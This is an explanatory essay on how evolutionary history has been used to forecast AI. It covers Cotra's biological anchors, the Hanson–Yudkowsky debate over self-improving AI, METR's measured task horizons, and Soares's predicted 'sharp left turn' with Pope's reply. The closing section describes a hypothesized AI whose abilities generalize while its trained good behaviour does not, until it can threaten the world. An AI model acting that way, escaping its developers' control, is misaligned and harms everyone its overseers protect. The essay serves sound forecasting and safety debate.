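*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made evolution one part of a much larger forecast of when developers could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI). The term means AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected how quickly computers would get cheaper, spending would rise and algorithms would improve.

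Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors, for the first step. Several depend on a "horizon", roughly how long a learner must act before it can tell whether a change in its behaviour helped. The weights below come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median total operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to about 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
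| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 20% |
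| Evolution | What all animal brains computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low. Together with the projections, these estimates gave a median date of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the sum behind the last row. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed an average population of 10^21 animals, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, 10^4 operations per second:

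10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41

Shulman and Bostrom's corrected low end, 10^34 operations per second for a year, comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations in total, since a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds. This is very close to Cotra's figure, but partly by chance. A nematode has only about 300 neurons, so Cotra assumed far fewer neurons than they did, but more computation for each. Their high end is ten orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure.

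### The cost of a world

Brains evolved by controlling bodies in a complicated environment, and a simulation of evolution would need computing power to reproduce that environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's total leaves out this computing power and so may not be an upper bound.

The size of the omission depends on how detailed the simulated world must be. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, which is negligible compared with 10^41. But that covers only one small world, and giving each of Cotra's 10^21 animals its own surroundings of that quality would take about 5 × 10^48 operations. The blogger Meandering Moose wanted every atom simulated and arrived at 10^60 operations, while allowing only one operation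 per atom per second.

Ege Erdil tried to avoid the problem by starting from energy. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, so the energy the Earth receives from the Sun limits how much computation could have happened here. After rough deductions for inefficiency, Erdil got 10^45 operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain and got 6 × 10^40, close to Cotra's figure. However, they point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself did, so a limit on what the Earth computed doesn't limit what a simulation of it would require.

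Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. An artificial environment designed to reward reasoning might well need less computing power, but nobody has shown that one would be enough to produce intelligence. Until someone does, 10^41 is an estimate of how much computation brains performed over evolutionary history, and only a tentative bound on how much engineers would need.

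### The cost of luck

Mark Xu, in a summary of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, pointed out that forecasters who use evolution as a bound have mostly ignored observation selection effects. If intelligence evolves on only one in *N* planets like ours, a simulation of one planet's history will probably fail to produce it, and engineers should expect to need about *N* simulations. The corrected bound is therefore *N* × 10^41. This correction hardly matters if *N* is 10, but it makes the bound useless if *N* is 10^1000.

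Erdil estimated the correction using Robin Hanson's model, in which about one planet in 10^20 gives rise to a civilization that expands through space. Applying those odds directly would raise the bound to 10^61, but one long simulation is far more useful than many short ones. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing *n* improbable steps grows roughly as the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, about Hanson's estimate, a run only 10^(20/6), or about 2,000, times longer offsets odds of 1 in 10^20. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which gives a bound of up to 10^47.

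Erdil also argued that it might be zero. The abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have appeared in the last 10 million years, whereas Hanson's model puts the latest hard step around 300 million years ago. However, that figure is only an average, and the appearance of humans may itself have been the last hard step.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. In the essay's imagined dialogue, one character calculates that all brains before modern humans performed about 10^43 operations, and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that "the resource gets consumed differently". A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that this inference is absurd because they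 know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance does not make comparing their computation any more valid.

Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed for AI falls as people learn more about how to build it. Biology supplies one data point, the computation needed with no such knowledge. In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed roughly on time, but human-level AI had not been developed by then.

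Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had already set out an answer in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. In reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that Cotra's estimates describe a brute-force route to AI without assuming that AI will arrive by any particular route. If someone finds a route needing less computing power, AI will arrive earlier.

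Karnofsky's reply works better for evolution than for the other anchors. The brain's 20 watts is not an upper bound on the power AI needs, since the data centres that train it use millions of times more. Engineers can be much less efficient than nature, so a quantity from biology is a bound only if they have some way to do at least as well. For evolution they have one in principle, which is to simulate it. The bound then holds even if every practical method uses computation quite differently, provided the simulated world is good enough and luck played a small part in evolution. Engineers have no such method for the lifetime anchor, because nobody knows how to write the learning algorithm of a child's brain.

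But Cotra used the evolution figure as an estimate as well as a bound. She gave a 10% weight to the hypothesis that the computation required for training "will resemble" that done by all animal brains. Yudkowsky's objection applies in full to this hypothesis, because nothing about evolution's total suggests that a different process would need a similar amount.

### The figures in 2026

The largest training run of known size is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison must account for five years of later improvements. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year, which makes Grok 4's training equivalent to roughly 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI also finds that the computation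 used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs of late 2026 are equivalent to a few times 10^30 operations. That is near Cotra's short-horizon anchor and less than a ten-billionth of the evolution anchor.

In February 2026 Alexander wrote that AI systems were about to manage tasks that take a person a day. In November the evaluator METR reported that public models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI systems don't meet Cotra's definition, because they have not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Still, much of what human intelligence does has turned out to take far fewer than 10^41 operations.

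The comparison makes engineers look slightly more efficient than they are, because evolution's total includes every animal that failed, while Epoch AI's figure covers a single training run and none of the experiments before it. Even if those experiments took a thousand times as much computation as the run, evolution's total would still be more than ten million times larger. No estimate of training computation includes the computation needed to evolve the people who wrote the training text.

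The upper bound of 10^41 has held, but nobody has seriously tested it. It would be disproved only if someone used that much computation and still did not get a human-level mind. If the computation used in training runs grew fivefold a year, it would reach 10^41 about twenty years after Grok 4. The success of gradient descent also does not show whether a simulation of evolution would have worked, since nobody has run one on anything like this scale.

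The figure looks far too high as a forecast of what AI would need, but it had little effect on Cotra's date. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and attributes the error mainly to Cotra's projection that algorithmic progress would be about 30% a year, when it turned out to be about 200%. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

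Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and now looks right about that, though for a different reason from the one he gave. He suspected that scaling up the design of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop helping not far beyond that model, and that researchers would reach human-level AI by another method. Alexander observes that researchers had not switched methods by early 2026, and that the existing one had kept improving.

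## The growth of the human brain as evidence about the speed of AI progress

Yudkowsky's own case for fast progress uses a different part of evolutionary history, the few million years in which ape brains evolved into human brains. In late 2008 he debated what this period implies about AI with Hanson, who is best known here for his work on hard steps but mainly studies economic growth. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

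Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that few developments in history would match its impact. By Hanson's account, they disagreed most about whether a single hand-programmed AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

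*Surprised by Brains* presents an imagined argument between Believer and Skeptic. Skeptic points out that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with early humans, and infers that they will be 95% as good at trading ideas. Believer replies that the returns on a more complex brain might be discontinuous, so that one missing part could make the difference between walking and flying. Asked why, Believer answers "Good question" and offers several guesses. In a later post, Yudkowsky guessed that a better model of other minds led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He added that it is hard to tell from the fossils what happened in what order.

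### How a human brain differs from a chimpanzee's

| | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 390 cm³ | about 1,350 cm³ |
| Neurons in the whole brain | about 28 billion (estimated) | about 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 6 to 7 billion (estimated) | about 16 billion |

The human figures come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found a way to count neurons without relying on thin slices of tissue. She dissolves a brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei that belong to neurons and counts a sample under a microscope. She found that the relationship between brain size and neuron number differs between groups of mammals. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, brain mass and neuron number rise roughly in proportion. The human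 brain is a scaled-up primate brain in the sense that it has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size.

More neurons don't always mean more intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and its cortex has fewer than a chimpanzee's. A neuron count also leaves out how the neurons are connected. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepts that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains but thinks most of the difference is "almost certainly algorithmic". He argues that the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

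The recent history of AI supports him on this. Developers have tripled the computation used in training many times, and no single tripling has produced anything like the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. Either the human gain required better design as well as more neurons, or much of it came from culture.

### The inference from selection pressure

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper turns the comparison with chimpanzees into an argument about returns, meaning how much intelligence each further unit of improvement effort yields. It runs as follows:

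1. Natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout mammalian evolution.
2. Later improvements to hominid brains did not take far longer to evolve than earlier ones.
3. So the returns on improving brains did not diminish sharply on the way to human intelligence.
4. An AI that improves itself would face similar returns, but its rate of improvement would rise with its intelligence, whereas natural selection exerted a roughly steady pressure.
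5. So its intelligence would grow faster and faster.

Yudkowsky calls the fourth step "folding in" the curve. Some simple mathematics shows what it does. Let *W* be the total optimization, or improvement effort, that has gone into a mind, and *I*(*W*) the intelligence that results. Under steady selection, *W* grows at a constant rate. When the mind does the work, *W* grows at a rate that depends on *I*, and the simplest assumption is

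d*W*/d*t* = *I*(*W*)

The outcome then depends on the shape of *I*, as these four examples illustrate.

| Returns | Growth of intelligence under steady selection | Growth when the mind improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| *I* = log *W* | Slows down sharply | Still slows down sharply |
| *I* = √*W* | Slows down | Steady, in a straight line |
| *I* = *W* | Steady, in a straight line | Exponential |
| *I* = *W*² | Speeds up | Reaches infinity in a finite time |

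A real system would hit physical limits before reaching infinity. Yudkowsky thinks the hominid record looks linear or somewhat better than linear, as in the last two rows.

Even if he is right, exponential growth need not be explosive. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for a long time, and that growth is not considered explosive. The speed depends on the doubling time, which we cannot infer for AI from the fossil record. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each round of fission released 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the one before. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, because growth depended on the small share of neutrons that atoms emit after a delay. Without the delay, the same factor would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. AI's doubling time depends heavily on whether each round of improvement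 has to wait for a new chip factory or only for new software.

The evidence for step 2 is thin. Yudkowsky cites 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He anticipates the objection that these three markers are arbitrary and that nobody has shown the two gains in intelligence to be comparable. He answers that brain sizes, preserved tools and campfires "just sort of look linear". He also argues that if returns had diminished strongly, other species would have nearly caught up with humans, just as millions of species are poisonous and no single one dominates. But humans may have eliminated their closest competitors, which weakens this argument.

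### Whether selection on brains intensified

Time is also a poor measure of *W* if selection for intelligence grew stronger. Yudkowsky thinks it almost certainly did, because competition between humans depends on who has the better brain much more often than competition between scorpions does. If selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the last 1.8 million years might include as much optimization of brains as all of earlier animal history, and the returns on each unit of optimization would be far lower than the dates suggest.

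His reply uses a standard result from population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and if it does spread it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that gives

2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations

and a 6% chance of success. With an advantage of 0.03%, the time rises to about 87,500 generations and the chance falls to 0.06%. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. Many mutations can spread at once, but one that helps only in the presence of another must wait until the other is common, and at 87,500 generations each, only three or four could have followed in sequence. So if improvements to the brain had become nearly worthless, its evolution would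 have almost stopped.

This sets a minimum for the fitness each mutation added, but an AI designer wants to know how much intelligence it added, and a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness. In a contest for mates or status, for example, someone only slightly cleverer than the rivals may win the whole prize. Yudkowsky recognizes this possibility and says it should lower the estimate, but he regards accounts that would need it to explain the whole record as "baroque". That seems too quick, because his own cascade includes this kind of contest.

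### The inference from brain size

A separate argument in the same paper starts from the cost of a brain:

1. The body can spend its energy on any organ, and a human brain uses about 20% of it.
2. In a species that has settled into equilibrium, the last unit of energy spent on the brain raises fitness about as much as the last unit spent on, say, the immune system. Otherwise selection would favour moving energy from one to the other.
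3. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If further thinking brought little benefit, or further neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink.
4. Hominid brains instead grew, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's by Yudkowsky's figure.
5. So better design must have raised the return on larger brains. Extra neurons still added useful thinking, and extra thinking still added fitness.

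Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting because each dollar buys more light.

The fifth step assumes that energy stayed equally hard to obtain. If food became easier to get or digest, a larger brain could be worth the energy it uses even with no improvement in design. Herculano-Houzel has argued that cooking had this effect and so partly explains the brain's growth. She calculated that a primate with a human's body and brain would need more than nine hours a day to eat enough raw food.

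Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold increase reveals "very little quantitatively" about returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, so selection for size was probably not strong in the recent past. He does think the record rules out the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware, since hominids did not need brains a hundred times larger. That conclusion is useful against the claim that intelligence must level off near the human level, but it doesn't show how fast an AI would pass that level.

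### Hanson's tested abstractions

Hanson replied to the 2008 version in a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", which questioned its method. To calculate the force of a hammer's blow, he notes, we need its length and the mass of its head, but to decide whether it would look good on a wall, we need its texture and colour. Each purpose calls for a different abstraction, a description that keeps some features and ignores the rest. Hanson argues that a comparison is only as good as the abstraction behind it. He prefers the abstractions economists use to study innovation and growth, because thousands of researchers have tested them on many different cases. In those terms, the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry are similar events because each sped up growth.

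Yudkowsky asked where Hanson's abstractions came from. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from knowing what its chemistry does to nerves and muscles. The second method can work for a substance that nobody has drunk. He thought nobody could have predicted the origin of life from its similarity to an earlier event, and that self-improving AI would be just as new. Putting "humans, farming, and industry" in one class with AI already assumes that they are alike. In 2013 Yudkowsky added that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had put AI in a class with the steady improvement of computer chips, while another writer had put it with failed prophecies of a new world, and they had no rule for deciding who was right.

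Yudkowsky's criticism also applies to his own evidence. He described the step from primate to human intelligence as a "sample size of one", produced by a process very different from human thought. Anyone who uses that step to forecast AI needs a causal account of why it happened, and Believer offered only guesses.

Hanson also argued that humans advanced so far beyond chimpanzees because a useful mutation in early humans could not pass to another species, so it could spread only as humans did. Useful ideas, by contrast, pass between people through imitation and trade, which is why farming and industry gave their inventors smaller relative gains. Hanson's modern example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and video conferencing in 1968 and planned to use its tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that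 tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

On this account, what happened to chimpanzees is a guide to AI only if advances in AI are as hard to copy as genes. Yudkowsky answered that they would be for humans, because a person could not install a better cortical algorithm even if AI systems traded improvements with one another. His answer addresses who would benefit from the advances, but it does not show that one AI project would leave the others behind, which is what Hanson doubted.

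Hanson also expected rapid change. According to Yudkowsky, he predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

### Christiano's changed target

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor in this debate. Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be an emulation of a scanned human brain, but machine learning has progressed much faster than brain scanning, so his detailed forecasts now look much less plausible. Christiano also expected gradual change, but he had a better answer to the argument from chimpanzees.

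Christiano argued in 2018, in remarks quoted at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on the abilities that made humans so successful. He would therefore not find it strange if a few small modifications greatly improved those abilities in a chimpanzee. Once selection began to favour such abilities, the easy improvements came quickly.

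Dog breeding offers a rough parallel. Sheepdogs are excellent at herding sheep, while wolves, their close relatives, are useless at it. A graph of herding ability over the history of the dog family would stay flat for a long time and then jump, but nobody concludes from this that herding requires a secret ingredient.

Yudkowsky had already considered a rise in selection on brains, but only to correct the estimate of how much selection had taken place. Christiano's argument is about what was being selected for. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy improvements early. An AI well short of human ability should therefore already be valuable, even though a chimpanzee would be of little use in an office. This part of the forecast has held up well. By early 2025 companies were paying billions of dollars for language models that still failed most software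 tasks that take a person several hours.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, reached a similar view in a 2018 review. It judged the argument from hominids weak, because evolution does not seem to have optimized for what humans turned out to be good at. Humans may not be so far ahead of other apes at what evolution did select for.

However, nobody knows when the target changed. If it changed when stone tools appeared, around three million years ago, most of the growth in brain size could have come afterward. But farming and industry both arose in the last 12,000 years or so, with little further change in the brain. A new target for genetic selection doesn't explain them well, which leaves a strong role for culture.

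The argument for a sudden jump in AI therefore depends on three claims that the comparison with chimpanzees does not establish: that human success came mainly from individual intelligence, that evolution had been favouring intelligence for a long time before the human jump, and that AI research will encounter whatever caused that jump. Each claim is open to serious doubt. A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that a modest change to a mind can have enormous effects on what it achieves.

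### Tasks, hours and prediction errors

In 2008 neither side could measure how fast AI was approaching human ability, but researchers now can, though imperfectly. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at METR, proposed a measure called the *time horizon*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes successfully 50% of the time.

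ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The older rate multiplies the horizon by a little over three each year, and the latest by ten. *METR Time Horizons* had expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which had not yet come.

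People who follow the numbers closely have found them hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. In March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called such forecasts "much too conservative". In November, METR's figure was up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, so the January median was not far off.

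The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Another measure, which doesn't use human timings, is a language model's *pretraining loss*, its average error in predicting text before the later stages of training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on code that was not in their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster.

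### The problem of units

These measures have no common unit, and the choice of unit can decide the argument. From 2022 to 2025, the computation used in the largest training runs grew exponentially, while the loss of OpenAI's models fell by a roughly constant amount each year. Measured by loss, exponentially more hardware brought only steady gains, which is the pattern Yudkowsky thought hominid history had ruled out. It is also true that the length of tasks models could complete grew exponentially over the same years.

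Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units like a thermometer's, so a score can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. For example, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are scarcely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises by a roughly constant amount each time the task length doubles. The best models had passed the range by early 2025, so it cannot explain the acceleration since then.

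The original comparison has the same difficulty. In 2026 the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued against placing chimpanzees, humans and AI systems on a single scale of intelligence. An AI can be far better than any person at one task and worse than most at another. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If no single scale runs from chimpanzees to humans to AI, nobody can use one to measure AI's progress or extrapolate it.

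### Why progress sped up

If Yudkowsky's feedback loop holds, AI progress should accelerate as AI begins to do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this acceleration inside one leading developer. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't fully check these findings, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation would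 give superintelligence within a year.

There are less dramatic explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread with later additions, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once by a factor of about two, in 2024 and late 2025 respectively. If AI assistance were driving a loop, one might expect repeated acceleration. A single speedup at each company fits the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a new technique that rewards a model for reaching correct answers. To explain the loss figures, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once.

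The loss figures also disagree with broader measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Two indices that combine many tests show no break in trend like OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. The sevenfold figure is therefore poor evidence of a sevenfold speed-up in AI capabilities.

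Christiano's explanation of the human jump, a change of target followed by rapid gains, also seems to fit AI's shift to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers had deliberately focused their training. It found no visible acceleration on the fourth, which recent training had not focused on. But Christiano had used this explanation to argue that AI would *not* repeat the human jump, because he assumed developers would aim at usefulness throughout. They did, but what they actually trained for changed from predicting text to solving problems, and progress then jumped to a faster rate.

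### Whose expectations the measurements fit

So far the record fits Christiano's view best. AI systems became useful long before they matched people, and their abilities have followed trends that forecasters could extrapolate, though the trends have steepened. Hanson was right that innovations would spread between companies, since several have stayed close to the frontier and adopted one another's methods. He was wrong about emulations and about how long other routes to AI would take.

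Yudkowsky was right that returns need not diminish near the human level, but the sudden rise of a single project that he expected has not happened. He also expected a self-improving mind either to stall or to break through, with only a narrow band of steady progress in between. AI research in 2026 appears to be in that band. But his prediction was about a mind improving without outside help, and people still direct AI research. The band may also take only a year or two to cross.

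AI's effects could change suddenly even if its test scores rose smoothly. Hominid brains grew over two million years or more with no single leap in size, yet humans had almost all of their effect on the planet at the end of that period. Christiano's economic test for a slow takeoff is still undecided, because world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one.

The comparison with brains now adds very little to estimates of the speed of AI progress, because it never supplied a doubling time and METR has measured one. Its remaining use is as evidence against the assumption that progress must slow as AI approaches human ability. Neither evolution nor METR's measurements show signs of a barrier near that level.

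## Human culture and the predicted "sharp left turn" in AI

Humans landed on the Moon with brains that natural selection had shaped for a very different life, without first going through generations of selection for rocket engineering. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that Yudkowsky co-founded, uses this example in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) to explain the "sharp left turn" he expects in AI. He predicts that one team's system will at some point generalize so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world more or less by itself.

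Soares adds that the system's trained good behaviour will not generalize along with its abilities, and he cites how humans departed from genetic fitness as support. But the claim about abilities does not depend on this one.

Soares expects this because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies to every sum about bags of apples. He argues that a system that gets close enough to this structure will go on to acquire it, and will then do well on problems it never trained on. He does not assume that the system redesigns itself, since humans far outperform other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

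Soares also appeals to the historical record. Natural selection produced *Homo sapiens*, which then "sharply kinked" measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But the timing fits his argument poorly. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and the first balloon carried people in 1783, so nobody flew for 99.9% of the species' history. Something other than the individual brain must explain most of that delay. Soares knew that critics would say the decisive change was culture, but chose not to argue the point.

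### Pope's bottleneck

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, did argue it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which won a first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, explains the human jump by a peculiarity of evolution. In most species, one generation goes like this:

1. Young animals start with little more than what their genes supply.
2. They learn throughout their lives, and together their brains take many billions of learning steps.
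3. They die, and what they learned disappears.
4. Some had more offspring than others, so the mix of genes in the species shifts slightly.

Evolution is a slow outer process, and learning in each brain is a fast inner one. Before humans, only the results of evolution carried over between generations. Humans also pass some of what they learn to their children, who therefore start with better material to learn from.

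Pope estimates how much difference this made. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second, and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates in the time that natural selection makes one. Pope rounds this to 1.2 billion. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters its culture, that still leaves

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

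so culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes.

This calculation assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a round of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but the two have no common unit, and a round of selection acts on many genes across a whole population at once. The calculation supports the claim that culture is faster more strongly than it supports any particular figure. If one part in a million survived instead, culture would still be 1,200 times faster. The calculation cannot settle whether early human culture took off in this way, which is a historical question.

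On this account, brains could have improved smoothly all along. The improvements had little effect while what each individual learned was lost when it died, and a huge effect once that learning was passed on.

Pope argues that training a neural network has no such bottleneck. Gradient descent changes the network's parameters directly, and each change builds on the last. To imitate evolution, a developer would have to let a network learn for billions of steps, delete it, slightly adjust the design of the next one and begin again. Developers instead put most of the computation for a large model into one long run. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, because extensive tuning at full size was not feasible. Researchers have also tried training methods with an inner and an outer loop. One method used 10 to 40 times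 more computation on the inner loop, but researchers in a later study removed almost all of that loop and got about the same performance.

One fact seems to count against him: developers train each new model from scratch, which looks rather like a death. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before, so little is lost. For example, if each model uses five times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used

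1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

as much as the newest. A developer who could somehow reuse all of that would gain 25%, which is trivial beside a factor of 100,000.

### The exploding cars of EVO-Inc.

Pope illustrates the argument with a parable about engineers trying to build reliable cars. Their prototypes cannot yet carry as much as one strong person, and none has caught fire. Someone warns that more powerful versions will burst into flames, because cars made by another company, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and discover that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc. and that its cars exploded because they had armed landmines for hubcaps.

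The parable is meant to show that we can learn nothing from a past failure once we know what caused it and that the cause is absent from our own case. Basing precautions on that failure could even mislead us. For example, engineers who looked only at EVO-Inc.'s crash data might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from igniting.

The landmines stand for the way optimization was split in evolution between an outer process and an inner learner. Pope says a developer would repeat the human jump for the same reasons only by creating an inner learner whose measure of success did not include human goals, giving it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He thinks no sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about the AI's ability.

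The parable makes the case look stronger than it is. Nobody doubts that a landmine explains an explosion, but the claim that a bottleneck in transmission explains the rise of humans is a hypothesis and much harder to check.

### Two routes to a fast takeoff

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. He accepts two ways in which one could happen:

- AI systems contribute to AI research, and progress bends sharply upward around the time their contributions exceed those of people.
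- AI systems seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. An AI that wanted to get better at bioengineering, for instance, might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do.

He expects either route to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general. Humans became good at so many things because many generations of what we now call science widened what there was to learn from, not because of a small change to the brain. An AI should therefore become more general only as its training data widens.

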